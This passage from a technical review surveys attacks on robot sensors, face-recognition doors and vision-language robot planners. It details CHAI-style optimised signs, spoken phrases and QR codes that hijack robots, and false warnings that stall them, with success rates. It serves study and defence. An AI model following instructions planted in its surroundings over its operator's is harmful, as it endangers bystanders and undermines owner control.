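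The team calls its method "Real-Sim-Real". It recorded the effects of some attacks on real sensors and took the effects of others from published work, then reproduced them in LIBERO, the simulator used for the patch attacks. It compared four VLAs there on four sets of tasks. It then used the settings found in simulation to attack a real Franka arm fitted with two cameras and a microphone, running each condition ten times.

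Each cell in the table gives the average simulated success rate across the four task sets, calculated from the published results, followed by the number of real runs completed out of ten. The simulated camera attacks are at their strongest setting.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% / 5 | 97% / 8 | 94% / 10 | 86% / 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0% / 0 | 48% / 0 | 53% / 0 | 61% / 0 |
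| Light projection | 39% / 0 | 93% / 1 | 91% / 1 | 84% / 0 |
| Laser colour strips | 6% / 0 | 83% / 0 | 76% / 3 | 78% / 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 46% / 0 | 96% / 0 | 93% / 6 | 84% / 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2% / 0 | 66% / 0 | 76% / 0 | 76% / 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% / 0 | 45% / 0 | 61% / 1 | 68% / 0 |
| Voice denial of service | 0% / 0 | 62% / 7 | 18% / 0 | 38% / 3 |
| Voice spoofing | 47% / 3 | 2% / 0 | 78% / 9 | 86% / 9 |

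Lu and colleagues' view that simulation and reality agree strongly seems fair for the voice attacks, but the simulator badly underestimated several of the camera attacks. Light projection, for instance, barely affected π0-fast in simulation but stopped it completely on the real arm. The researchers suspect that π0 and π0-fast had memorised how scenes, instructions and movements go together in the simulated tasks. That would help much less on the real arm, for which the models had only an hour of training data.

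Some robots may have worked without an instruction because each simulated scene was paired with only one task, so a model could guess the task from the picture. In the set where one scene could be paired with several tasks, voice denial of service cut the success rate to about 10% or less for all four models.

A failed task is not necessarily dangerous. The spoofed voice command was to stay still, so OpenVLA-OFT's near-total failure came from following a command that would rarely hurt anyone. But on the real arm, the attacks taken together also led to dropped objects, collisions, grasps of the wrong object and erratic movement.

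As a defence, the team retrained the models with attacked pictures making up 30% of the data. Against medium-strength ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's average success rose from almost zero to 44%, and its performance without an attack fell by about 3 percentage points. Its average success against electromagnetic truncation reached only 16%. This kind of training is much more practical here than against the optimised textures in the previous section, because those took hours to generate and simulated stripes and blur take little time. However, the evaluation used the same six kinds of camera attack as the training and took place in simulation, where the attacks had already looked too mild.

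### A magnet under a sticker

Touch sensors help a robot grip firmly without crushing what it holds. In one common type, pressure moves a magnet inside a soft pad, and small magnetometers underneath measure the change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *PhantomTac* that a magnetic tag about half a millimetre thick, hidden under a label on the object, can make these sensors report a false force even after the attacker has left.

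The sensors partly cancel outside magnetism by subtracting the readings of neighbouring magnetometers. If the earth's field adds 5 units to each of two neighbouring readings, the difference between them stays the same. A small magnet very close to the pad might add 40 units to one reading and 10 to the other, and the sensor registers the extra 30 as force. This explains why earbuds had no lasting effect on one maker's sensor even though their magnetic field was stronger than the small magnet's.

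The researchers fitted a touch sensor to a small robot arm, which gripped a paper box until the sensor measured 1.3 to 2 newtons. A tag that raised the reading made the gripper stop closing too early, and the box fell while the arm was moving it. A tag that lowered the reading made the gripper keep squeezing until it crushed the box. A Unitree G1 humanoid was supposed to stop when it touched a vase, but a tag that lowered the reading made it push the vase over. Without a tag, each robot completed all 20 of its trials.

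The tag worked in more than 95% of trials when the arm gripped within 8 mm of the expected spot, although this test covered only the attack that makes the arm drop the box. A packing line that handles identical boxes is therefore a better target than a robot that grips each object differently. The attacker also has to know the sensor model and study a copy beforehand. Both robots followed fixed paths and relied on touch alone to decide when to stop, so a robot that also checked its grip with a camera might have detected the problem.

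### A black picture and a frozen one

Attacks and ordinary faults can make a robot's camera images useless in different ways. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a camera that goes black with one that keeps sending an old image. They tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, with one camera watching the scene and another on the robot's wrist. The faults were simulated, but an intruder on the robot's network could freeze a camera feed deliberately.

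When the wrist camera failed at the start of a simulated task, π0.5 completed 21.3% of tasks if the picture went black and none if it froze. More seriously, the robot disturbed other objects in 42.7% of runs with a frozen picture, compared with 5.3% with a black one. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second in 36% of runs with a frozen picture and in none with a black one.

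The robots moved almost normally for about the first second after the picture from the wrist camera froze. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, the direction of their movements was almost unrelated to the normal direction. A likely reason is that the model keeps reaching because the picture never shows the gripper getting closer. A black picture at least contains no false information about where things are.

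A black picture can still be worse than a frozen one when the robot is already holding an object. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4% of runs with a black picture and 2% with a frozen one. A version trained without proprioception (the robot's measurements of its own joints and gripper) dropped it in 28.7% of runs with a black picture.

Helping a robot finish more tasks can also increase the damage it does. Suh and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the faulty picture with an average from normal pictures. When the scene camera's picture was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which it disturbed other objects doubled from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the black picture had made the robot move less, and that the replacement got it moving again without showing it what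 was in the way. When the picture was frozen, the same replacement reduced unwanted contact and excessive joint speeds.

On a real WidowX robot with the scene camera blacked out, the π0.5 model put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials, but the robot touched something else in two of those nine. Counting only completed tasks would have made those two look like ordinary successes.

### Range, equipment and line of sight

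Lu and colleagues do not give distances for their camera attacks, so it is hard to tell how close an attacker would have to stand.

| Attack | Main equipment | Range | Line of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech by ultrasound | Ultrasonic loudspeaker | 2 cm to 3 m in the 2017 tests | A clear path for the sound works best |
| False lidar points | Pulsed laser with precise timing, and a tracker if the target moves | Demonstrated indoors, from beside the route | Required |
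| Lidar jamming | Fast-pulsing laser | Depends on the laser and the lidar | Required |
| Electromagnetic attack on a lidar | Radio transmitter | Depends on the power and the lidar | Rough aim is enough |
| Laser or projected light into a camera | Laser or projector | Not given | To the lens, or for a projector to a surface in view |
| Electromagnetic attack on a camera | Radio transmitter | Not given | No clear view of the lens needed |
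| Ultrasound blur | Ultrasonic loudspeaker | Not given | A clear path for the sound |
| False touch | Thin magnetic tag | About 1 cm | Not needed |

The magnet would probably be the easiest to use against a warehouse robot, since it needs no power or aiming and can arrive on a parcel.

### When several sensors protect one another

A commonly suggested defence is for a robot with several sensors to compare them. Nagata and colleagues propose checking the position from the lidar against inertial sensors, which measure the robot's own movement and receive no laser light. When the two disagree too much, the robot ignores the lidar and navigates by inertial sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system detected 97% of the attacks.

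The first of those figures depends on how common attacks are. In a warehouse that goes years without one, nearly every alarm would be false, even if the detector worked just as well. Inertial navigation also becomes less accurate with time, so it can serve as a fallback during a short attack but not an indefinite one. Inertial sensors can be attacked too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite work in which sound waves made accelerometers register false movement.

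Cross-checking two sensors fails if an attacker can make them agree. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attacker who shows a car's camera and lidar the same false pedestrian or vehicle. The car's perception software accepted the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). The researchers inserted the false data directly, without building attack hardware. They copied the false objects from recordings of real ones, which a laser might not reproduce as neatly. The software's object detector, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar data alone, so the false camera image may have contributed little.

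A real attacker would need a clear line of sight to both sensors and would have to keep two devices aligned as the car moved. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, estimates that the two signals must be timed to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. In 50 milliseconds, a car at 15 metres per second moves 75 cm and a warehouse robot at 1.5 metres per second moves 7.5 cm, so slow robots are probably easier targets in this respect.

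A second sensor also does not help if the model has not learned to rely on it. When Suh and colleagues removed the objects from the wrist camera's picture, the success rate fell below 3%, although the scene camera still showed them. Training with occasional black pictures raised π0.5's success rate from 22% to 94.7% when the scene camera's picture was black.

Designers must also decide what happens when sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker targets a robot's camera and lidar together, with an independent 50% chance of corrupting each. If the robot stops whenever either sensor detects a person, the attacker can hide a person in 25% of attempts but cause a false stop in 75%. If it stops only when both detect a person, the figures are reversed. The first rule is safer for people nearby, but it makes it easier to disrupt a warehouse by triggering false stops.

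### What filters, shielding and timing checks cost

A filter has to act before the false signal becomes indistinguishable from a real one. A microphone's electronic filter acts after that point, so the maker would have to fit a new microphone that responds less to ultrasound. Zhang, Yan and colleagues also showed that software could recognise the injected speech from traces in the recording. Software is easier to add to existing devices but will sometimes reject a real user. A lidar's optical filter blocks other colours of light but has to let through the colour the lidar uses, which is also the colour the attacker uses.

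Metal shielding around cables and circuits reduces radio interference but adds weight and expense, and it cannot cover the opening through which a camera or lidar receives light. A touch sensor that measures a magnetic field is also hard to shield, because a magnetic shield over its soft pad would probably distort that field and make the pad less sensitive.

Randomly timed lidar pulses require a newer lidar and, as described above, do not stop jamming. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds* instead aims to recover the scene from the full returning light signal, before the lidar reduces it to points, but Nagata and colleagues note that most commercial lidars do not give users access to that signal. A frozen camera feed is much easier to detect. Software can check for identical frames, because image noise means that two live frames are almost never the same. However, an intruder who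 replays old moving footage would pass that check.

For touch sensors, Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose comparing the reported force with the gripper's motor current and movement. If the sensor reports a firm grip while the motor is drawing little current, the robot should treat the reading as unreliable. They published no test of this defence, and a force of one or two newtons may be too small to show clearly in the motor current.

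Such checks also take time, because a robot that reacts to a single odd reading will stop constantly, so it has to wait for several. The controllers in the PhantomTac experiments waited for five consistent readings, or about a tenth of a second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 cm in that time, which its designers have to add to its stopping distance.

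## Face recognition that controls a door

The face matcher is only one of several parts that determine whether the door opens.

### From the picture to the lock

The camera takes a picture, and software finds the face, aligns it and rejects images that are too dark or blurred. A liveness check then looks for signs that the face belongs to a living person and is not a photograph or a mask. If the picture passes, the matcher compares it with the employees' templates, and if a template is close enough, the terminal signals the lock to open.

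Anviz's *Cloud-based Face Recognition Time Clocks* lists two ways for the CX7, a terminal that holds up to 1,500 users, to signal a door to open. A relay is a switch in the terminal that can operate the lock directly. A Wiegand output sends an ID number along a cable to a separate door controller, which decides whether to open the door. A controller on the inner side of the wall is harder to reach, but anyone who controls the terminal can still send the controller an employee's number.

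An unauthorized person can get through the door in four ways. The first is a chance false match, when the person looks enough like an employee to be accepted. In a presentation attack, the intruder shows the camera an employee's face on a photograph, screen or mask, or wears something with an adversarial pattern. In an injection attack, the intruder feeds a false video into the system behind the camera. The intruder can also attack the terminal or the door controller directly, which bypasses face recognition.

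### The odds that a stranger matches somebody

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Patrick Grother tests face recognition at NIST, the US standards institute. His *Face Recognition* (2026) describes the threshold as a policy choice for the system's owner and cites Apple's claim of about one false match in a million for Face ID.

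A phone compares a face with its owner's, but a door may compare it with everybody's. If N people are enrolled and the FMR is f, the chance P that a stranger matches at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With 5,000 people enrolled and an FMR of one in a million, P is about 0.5%, so roughly one stranger in 200 could get in without trying to fool the system.

| False match rate per comparison | 100 people enrolled | 5,000 people enrolled |
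|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because they all use the same picture of the stranger. This makes little difference here, since P can never exceed N × f, which is also 0.5%. A bigger problem is that f varies between groups of people. For a matcher with a nominal FMR of 1 in 33,000, Grother shows that the rate among men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 when both men being compared were born in Poland, and 1 in 1,550, over 20 times the nominal rate, when both were born in Ghana. If the same ratio held at a door set to an FMR of one in a million, and the stranger and all 5,000 employees came from such a group, the stranger's chance of a false match would be about 10%.

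A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also more staff. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) reports that five leading algorithms failed to match about 0.2% of pairs of photos of the same person when the threshold was set to a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000. If 5,000 employees each arrived once a day, about ten would have to try again, and a stranger compared with all 5,000 would have a 39% chance of getting in. Tightening the FMR to one in a million would cut the stranger's chance to 0.5%, but more than ten employees would be rejected each day.

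Real rejections would probably be more common at either setting, because these figures come from police mugshots, whereas people at a door look down at their phones. Grother reports that both error rates rise as the head turns to the side, so a better-placed camera can reduce both. A newer matcher can also reduce both. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

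The owner can also require a card first and compare the face only with the cardholder's template. A stranger with a stolen card then has a one in a million chance of passing the face check, instead of one in 200.

### Photographs, screens and masks

Faces are easy to copy. As Grother points out, pictures of them are on social media and company websites, and anyone can take one in public. The door therefore depends heavily on its liveness check. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test one and defines two error rates:

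- **APCER** (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of fakes of one kind that the check accepts as genuine.
- **BPCER** (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine presentations that the check rejects as fakes.

Testers calculate APCER separately for each kind of fake because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a check stops all 200 printed photographs in a test but accepts 20 of 50 silicone masks. It has accepted 8% of the fakes overall, but its APCER for masks is 40%, and an intruder who knows this will use a mask. The mask must also resemble an employee closely enough for the matcher to accept it, so APCER alone is not the chance of getting in.

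BPCER can matter more to staff than the matcher's errors. A BPCER of 1% would turn away about 50 of the 5,000 employees on their first try each morning, while the matcher in the example above would turn away about ten.

NIST published its first test of such checks in September 2023, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* by Ngan, Grother and Hom. It covered 82 passive algorithms, which examine the picture without asking the person to blink or turn. One developer's rate of missed attacks (APCER) was near zero for printed photographs and screen replays, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test*. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several algorithms improved the results further. NIST tested only software, so the results are of little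 use in judging a terminal that also measures warmth or depth.

NIST used nine kinds of fake in its test and did not fully disclose what they were, according to ID Tech's *Aware outperforms in NIST's FATE presentation attack program*. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune their software to the test, but it leaves buyers unsure which fakes were used.

An APCER applies only to the kind of fake that the testers used, so a good result is little evidence that the software will detect new kinds. Software that has learned to spot the edges of a paper photograph may be no better at detecting silicone fakes. Grother describes the same weakness in software that detects morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces. Software that examines a single picture can detect morphs made by a program it has seen in training, but this ability does not carry over to unfamiliar methods.

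Even for a listed fake, a score of zero doesn't prove that the check will always stop it. If a laboratory presents one kind of mask 150 times and the check stops it every time, the true rate at which that mask gets through could still be as high as 2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That might be high enough for an intruder who can try repeatedly without attracting attention.

### Video that never passed through the lens

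An injection attack puts false biometric data into the system between the camera and the processing software. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* explains that attackers bypass the camera because good liveness checks easily recognise a fake shown on a screen. An injected video has no screen edges or reflections that would reveal it as fake.

Standards for detecting injection attacks are newer than those for detecting masks. The European standards body, CEN, published a technical specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in 2024. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against it in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027. It will probably grade attacks by complexity, according to Biometric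 Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. A separate ISO project, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*, is at an earlier stage.

The European specification mainly covers people who prove their identity remotely, for instance to open a bank account with their own phone. The customer controls the phone's camera and can replace its video. A door terminal's camera is inside a case that belongs to the building's owner, so an intruder would have to open the case or take over the software. The obvious defence is for the camera to sign its pictures cryptographically, so that the matcher can reject any others. The specification does not cover evaluating cryptographic hardware, so a pass would not show that this defence works.

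Remote injection becomes a more realistic threat if employees enrol from home with a selfie. Someone could inject another person's face during enrolment, and the door would then admit that person because their face matches the enrolled one. Morphs create a similar problem when a company accepts photographs by email, since one blended picture can match both an employee and an accomplice. Taking the enrolment picture at a staffed desk largely avoids both problems.

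### Terminals that opened without a face

In 2024 the security company Kaspersky described 24 flaws in a terminal from ZKTeco, a large maker of access-control equipment. The terminal accepts faces, cards, passwords and QR codes. According to Securelist's *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, the terminal's software passed the contents of a QR code to the user database without checking them properly, so a specially made code could make the terminal recognise its holder as a valid user. Password protection for one network service was off by default. Every service ran with the highest privileges, so a flaw in one could give an intruder control of the whole device.

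According to Biometric Update's *Kaspersky finds critical vulnerabilities in ZKTeco biometric access control terminal*, an intruder could combine flaws in the terminal to download employees' photographs, then use them for presentation attacks, which means showing them to the camera to pass as those employees. The terminal does, however, also check for warmth.

Kaspersky reported its findings to the manufacturer, ZKTeco, before publishing them. ZKTeco's *System Update Notification* (2024) announced firmware updates from 23 June that year for "minor vulnerabilities" in some standalone terminals. The timing suggests that these were the vulnerabilities Kaspersky found. If so, "minor" understated their severity. Mesnard-Sense and Barbé (2025), in *Vulnerable upgrade mechanism in Zkteco F18 device*, later reported a weakness in how a ZKTeco fingerprint reader installs updates and listed no fixed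 version. In September 2026 ZKTeco (2026) released fixes for unauthorised access and other flaws in its management software.

*Anviz Multiple Products* (April 2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws in every firmware version of two Anviz devices, the CX7 and the CX2 Lite. Anyone who could reach either device over the network could install firmware on it without logging in, a flaw that CISA rated 9.8 out of 10. On the CX7, they could also take a picture with the camera and retrieve a recent test photograph. Anviz did not respond to CISA. The agency knew of no attacks at the time and advised owners to keep such devices off the internet and behind a firewall.

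A more accurate face matcher would not have prevented any of this. The same was true of Koala, an older face-recognition system from Megvii, in which Trend Micro identified the network relay as the weakest part.

### Why a stolen template is worse than a stolen password

An employee whose face template is stolen cannot change their face as they would a leaked password. The door's owner can delete the template and enrol the employee again, but the same matcher will produce numbers close to the old ones, because it recognises people by comparing how close those numbers are. A thief could insert the stolen template into another system that uses the same matcher, or train a neural network to rebuild a likeness of the face from it.

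Websites protect passwords with a hash, a one-way calculation whose result changes completely if one character changes. This does not work for faces, because two pictures of the same person never produce exactly the same numbers and their hashes would look unrelated. Template protection instead has to hide the numbers while preserving a way to compare them. A simple method multiplies every template by a secret rotation R, which changes the numbers but leaves the distances between them alone:

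d(R·f(x), R·t) = d(f(x), t)

If someone steals the protected templates, the owner picks a new R and the stolen templates no longer match at the door. But the terminal needs R for every comparison, and a thief who also gets R can undo the rotation. Some other methods discard information so that nobody can fully reverse them, which tends to reduce accuracy. Others compare templates while they are still encrypted, which takes more computing.

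Under the standard ISO/IEC 24745, nobody should be able to recover the original biometric data from a protected template or link a person's templates in two databases, and the owner should be able to revoke a template and issue a new one. Even perfect protection can't replace the employee's face, which an intruder can still photograph in the street, so the liveness check has to work whether or not the database leaks. Template protection is also of little use if the terminal stores the original enrolment photographs next to the templates, as in the ZKTeco case.

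### The twin who is let in

Hanaoka and colleagues' results suggest that a door controlled by face recognition would nearly always open for an employee's identical twin, even if the twin had no permission to enter. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 for the general population, the five leading algorithms matched identical twins in at least 99.5% of comparisons and same-sex fraternal twins in 78% to 85%. The twins' photographs were taken on the same day, which may have made them look more alike, but algorithms also failed to tell same-sex twins apart in a second set of lower-quality immigration photographs.

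When a face recognition system opens a door for an enrolled person's twin, the error counts as a false match, because the matcher accepted two different people as one. It is also an attack if the twin came to steal, but not if they wandered in by mistake, and the camera records the same face in both cases. The liveness check worked correctly, because the twin is a living person showing their own face.

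This error is probably best described as a design limit, because the owner cannot correct it by adjusting the system. Identical twins score about as high as two pictures of the same person, and Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that a threshold strict enough to separate them would reject too many genuine users to be practical. The limit is also predictable, since Grother puts identical twins at about 0.7% of the US population, so a typical American workforce of 5,000 would include about 35. A promised false match rate of one in a million does not apply when the twin of one of those employees tries the door.

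Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that future matchers could use skin texture, which can differ between twins, but many current networks shrink or compress the picture and lose that detail. For now, the owner could ask employees with a twin to use a card or PIN in addition to their face. Paone (2014) notes that fingerprints and irises can also distinguish identical twins, but a terminal that accepts either a face or a fingerprint would still let the twin in.

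## Signs and speech that a robot takes as orders

In command injection through the scene, an attacker puts text or speech in a robot's surroundings, and the robot's model follows it even though the source has no authority to give orders. This is possible because a robot that can read and listen often has no list of people whose orders it should follow, whereas a face-recognition door has a list of people to admit. For example, a robot on its way to fetch a blue box might read a poster with instructions to go to the loading dock and drive there instead.

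### One network for the owner's words and everybody else's

Many robot planners are vision-language models (VLMs), which take pictures and text and produce text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write such a model as:

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

Here p is the written instruction and I is the camera picture. One part of the network, f_t, turns the instruction into lists of numbers, and another, f_v, does the same for the picture. A language model, f_l, then combines both and writes the answer y, such as "stop" or "turn left". A sign's words enter through f_v as part of the picture, but a model that has learned to read can respond to them much as it responds to typed words. Developers can train a model to give the owner's instruction more weight, but no separate mechanism enforces this learned tendency.

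The robot's software usually adds speech to the model's text input as a transcript. Some robots handle signs the same way. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers robots whose perception software reads a notice or an appliance label and adds the words to a list of observations. The list may have a heading such as "observations", but the model still has to learn not to treat an order in the list as an order to the robot.

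A person can usually read the message, unlike the pattern on an adversarial object, and may see that it is suspicious. The attack also differs from a harmful order given by the user, who has permission to instruct the robot. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a paper on AI agents that browse the web, assumes that the user's request is harmless and examines whether text on the screen diverts the agent from it. Whether the same words are an attack can depend on the robot's task. For example, a label that reads "Take the boxes to dock 3" is useful if the owner has told the robot to follow the labels.

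### CHAI and the choice of words and colours

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is an attack developed mainly at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The attacker cannot tamper with the robot or its software, but knows the robot's task and its model's standing instructions, and can send test pictures to the model.

A language model first proposes short phrases. The attacker adds each one to a set of pictures, and the model uses the results to propose more phrases. An optimiser then looks for the combination of phrase and colours that produces the answer the attacker wants in as many pictures as possible.

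A sign's wording matters more than its colour, but both can be necessary. When GPT-4o had to choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time. Well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and the full method, which combines well-chosen words with optimised colours, reached 72.8%. Optimising a sign over many pictures also helped it work on new views, as it does for adversarial patches. Signs optimised for a single view succeeded 84.4% of the time on that view and 48.4% on new ones, while signs optimised over many pictures stayed above 71% on both.

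The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, first without a sign and then with one. The optimiser had not used any of the simulator or street pictures in these tests.

| Test | Setting | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | Simulator pictures | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car | Simulator pictures | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
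| Car chooses its next move | Real street photographs, sign added digitally | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Physical, printed sign | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the route | Physical, printed sign | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

The best-known figure, 95.5%, is the highest attack success rate in simulated tracking of objects from a drone. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* repeats it, but gives 68.1% for drone landing where the paper has 72.8%. In another simulation, the model chose the landing site while the drone flew. It always picked the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when a sign presented that roof as safe.

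The physical tests took place in a university building, where a small robot car faced another one and should have stopped. The percentages seem to count the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The comparison runs had no sign, so they cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of having a sign there. In the digital tests, poor wording did badly, which suggests that the words matter a great deal.

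GPT-4o's written reasons identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that driving forward was safe. Better vision would probably not have helped, because the model had already detected the obstacle. A separate program that stops the car for obstacles, whatever the model decides, might have helped.

The police-car test fits the definition of command injection less well because nobody gave the drone an order. The attacker put false police markings on a civilian car, and the drone's software accepted it as the patrol car it was looking for. The same markings might fool a human officer. The 95.5% figure therefore measures how readily a model accepts a false label, which is not quite the same as following an attacker's instructions.

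Both models in these tests are now old. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested newer ones with text injected into images, though not on robots. With no defence in place, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with CHAI, but the newer models were clearly still vulnerable.

### Two robot dogs on stage

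At Taiwan's CYBERSEC conference in 2026, researchers from VicOne, which sells security for cars and robots, made a robot dog throw punches by showing it a flyer. VicOne had trained the dog's vision-language-action model itself, according to iThome's article on *Physical AI*. The dog took a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and traced a heart with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When the researchers placed the flyer, which had combat-related words in large bold type, over the picture of the woman, the dog switched from the heart to the punch.

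The demonstration does not establish that the dog read the words, because the flyer also covered the picture that normally produced the heart. A model with only a few trained responses might produce the wrong one when its usual cue disappears. iThome's account gives no success rate and does not mention the obvious control, a flyer with the same layout and harmless words. VicOne had also taught the dog to punch, so the demonstration is weak evidence about robots that people can buy. VicOne sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to choose a dramatic example.

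A Russian news report, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), describes a demonstration by a team called BT6 at Black Hat in August 2026. The team used a commercial robot, the Unitree Go2, with two of Google's robotics models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and gave it input only through its camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's context (the material it uses to choose an action), and the robot then behaved more aggressively. In another test, a QR code directed the robot to run up to a person wearing a certain kind of shoe and jump. Bystanders cannot read a QR code by eye, so they cannot always inspect the message used in a scene attack.

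BT6 divided the failures into three kinds. A stranger's instruction can make the robot move against its task or its safety rules, replace the operator as the source of orders, or lead the robot to ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later instructions. The last kind is probably the most worrying for an owner, who may be relying on a shouted "stop" to end the incident.

Antipov reports neither a success rate nor the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. It also doesn't show that a Go2 running its ordinary software would react the same way.

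### False warnings that make a robot stop

An attacker may be able to disrupt a warehouse just by giving its robots a false alarm. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (April 2026), Steinberg and Gal tested short, plausible safety warnings that an attacker could play through a hidden loudspeaker or send by ultrasound.

The robot was simulated. For each decision, a VLM received a computer-generated picture of a home, the current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person. The researchers put 15 warnings directly into the transcript, so they did not test a loudspeaker or speech recognition. They compared Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

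They also compared seven sets of standing instructions. They call all seven defences, although one is a baseline that tells the model to trust what it hears. The table gives averages across the four models for the five most effective warnings. The last column, calculated from the published results, also counts false alerts and stalling, in which the robot acknowledges the warning but does not get on with its task.

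| Instruction to the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio (baseline) | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the audio against the picture | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Become cautious instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

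Counting only complete stops makes the defences look much better than they were. When told to distrust all audio, Qwen3-VL stopped in 10% of trials but stalled in another 88%, often to explain that it would not act on the warning. The model also stalled often without a warning, so the attack caused only part of this, adding 31.5 percentage points.

When told to distrust all audio, the models mostly ignored real alarms as well as false ones, each responding to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. It is less certain how much the instruction caused this, because descriptions of hazards rarely stopped the robot in general. Across all models and instructions, the seven hazard warnings stopped the robot only 1.7% to 10.9% of the time, while a firmly worded order to stop worked 33.9% of the time.

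A model that has only the transcript cannot tell a prankster from a frightened worker who uses the same words, so some trade-off is unavoidable. The results suggest that the model uses other evidence when it can. A warning about an overheating motor, which the camera cannot check, worked 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a warning about a spill on the floor.

One loudspeaker can play several warnings, so more warnings are not necessarily better evidence. Two different warnings stopped Qwen3-VL in 90% of trials, while the same warning played twice stopped it in 46%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent confirmation, which would be sensible if they came from independent sources. The rule that waits for three signals is also weak because an attacker could play three. Under that rule, the robot would not respond to a worker who shouts once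 before a shelf falls.

A version of Qwen3-VL with most of its safety training removed stopped in 14.5% of attacks, about as often as the original (13.8%). The weakness therefore probably comes from a more general tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training.

### A handwritten sign in the aisle

Suppose a warehouse robot sent to collect a box finds a handwritten paper sign taped across the aisle that reads "wet floor, do not enter". The sign may have been written by a cleaner who ran out of proper signs or by someone who wants to delay the delivery. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls this kind of conflict between a user's instruction and a visible one "trust boundary confusion".

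A source check would verify that the writer has the authority to close the aisle. The warehouse could give cleaners printed signs with a code that the robot verifies, which would stop casual pranks. But the handwritten sheet would fail the check even if the floor was wet. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication works only where everyone entitled to give instructions is known in advance, as in a household. It fails on a public street, where a self-driving car has to respect a stranger holding a sign at roadworks. The check also has to happen before the words reach the model. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, telling the model to accept only registered voices did little good because a transcript contains no voice to check.

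Separating text from images would mean masking the sign before the planner receives the picture. The robot would then keep going unless its camera could recognise a thin film of water, which is difficult. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, warns that discarding all text loses useful information. It proposes a filter that finds each piece of text, scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is to be a malicious instruction, and obscures the suspicious ones. However, a filter that scores only the words would treat the cleaner's sign and the prankster's the same, because their wording is identical.

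The robot also can't tell whether the sign is genuine by comparing it with the task it was given. *Beyond the Verdict* treats a text as suspect if it is meant to divert the agent from the user's instruction. A genuine warning in this aisle would also be meant to do that, because the owner sent the robot down the aisle without knowing about the water.

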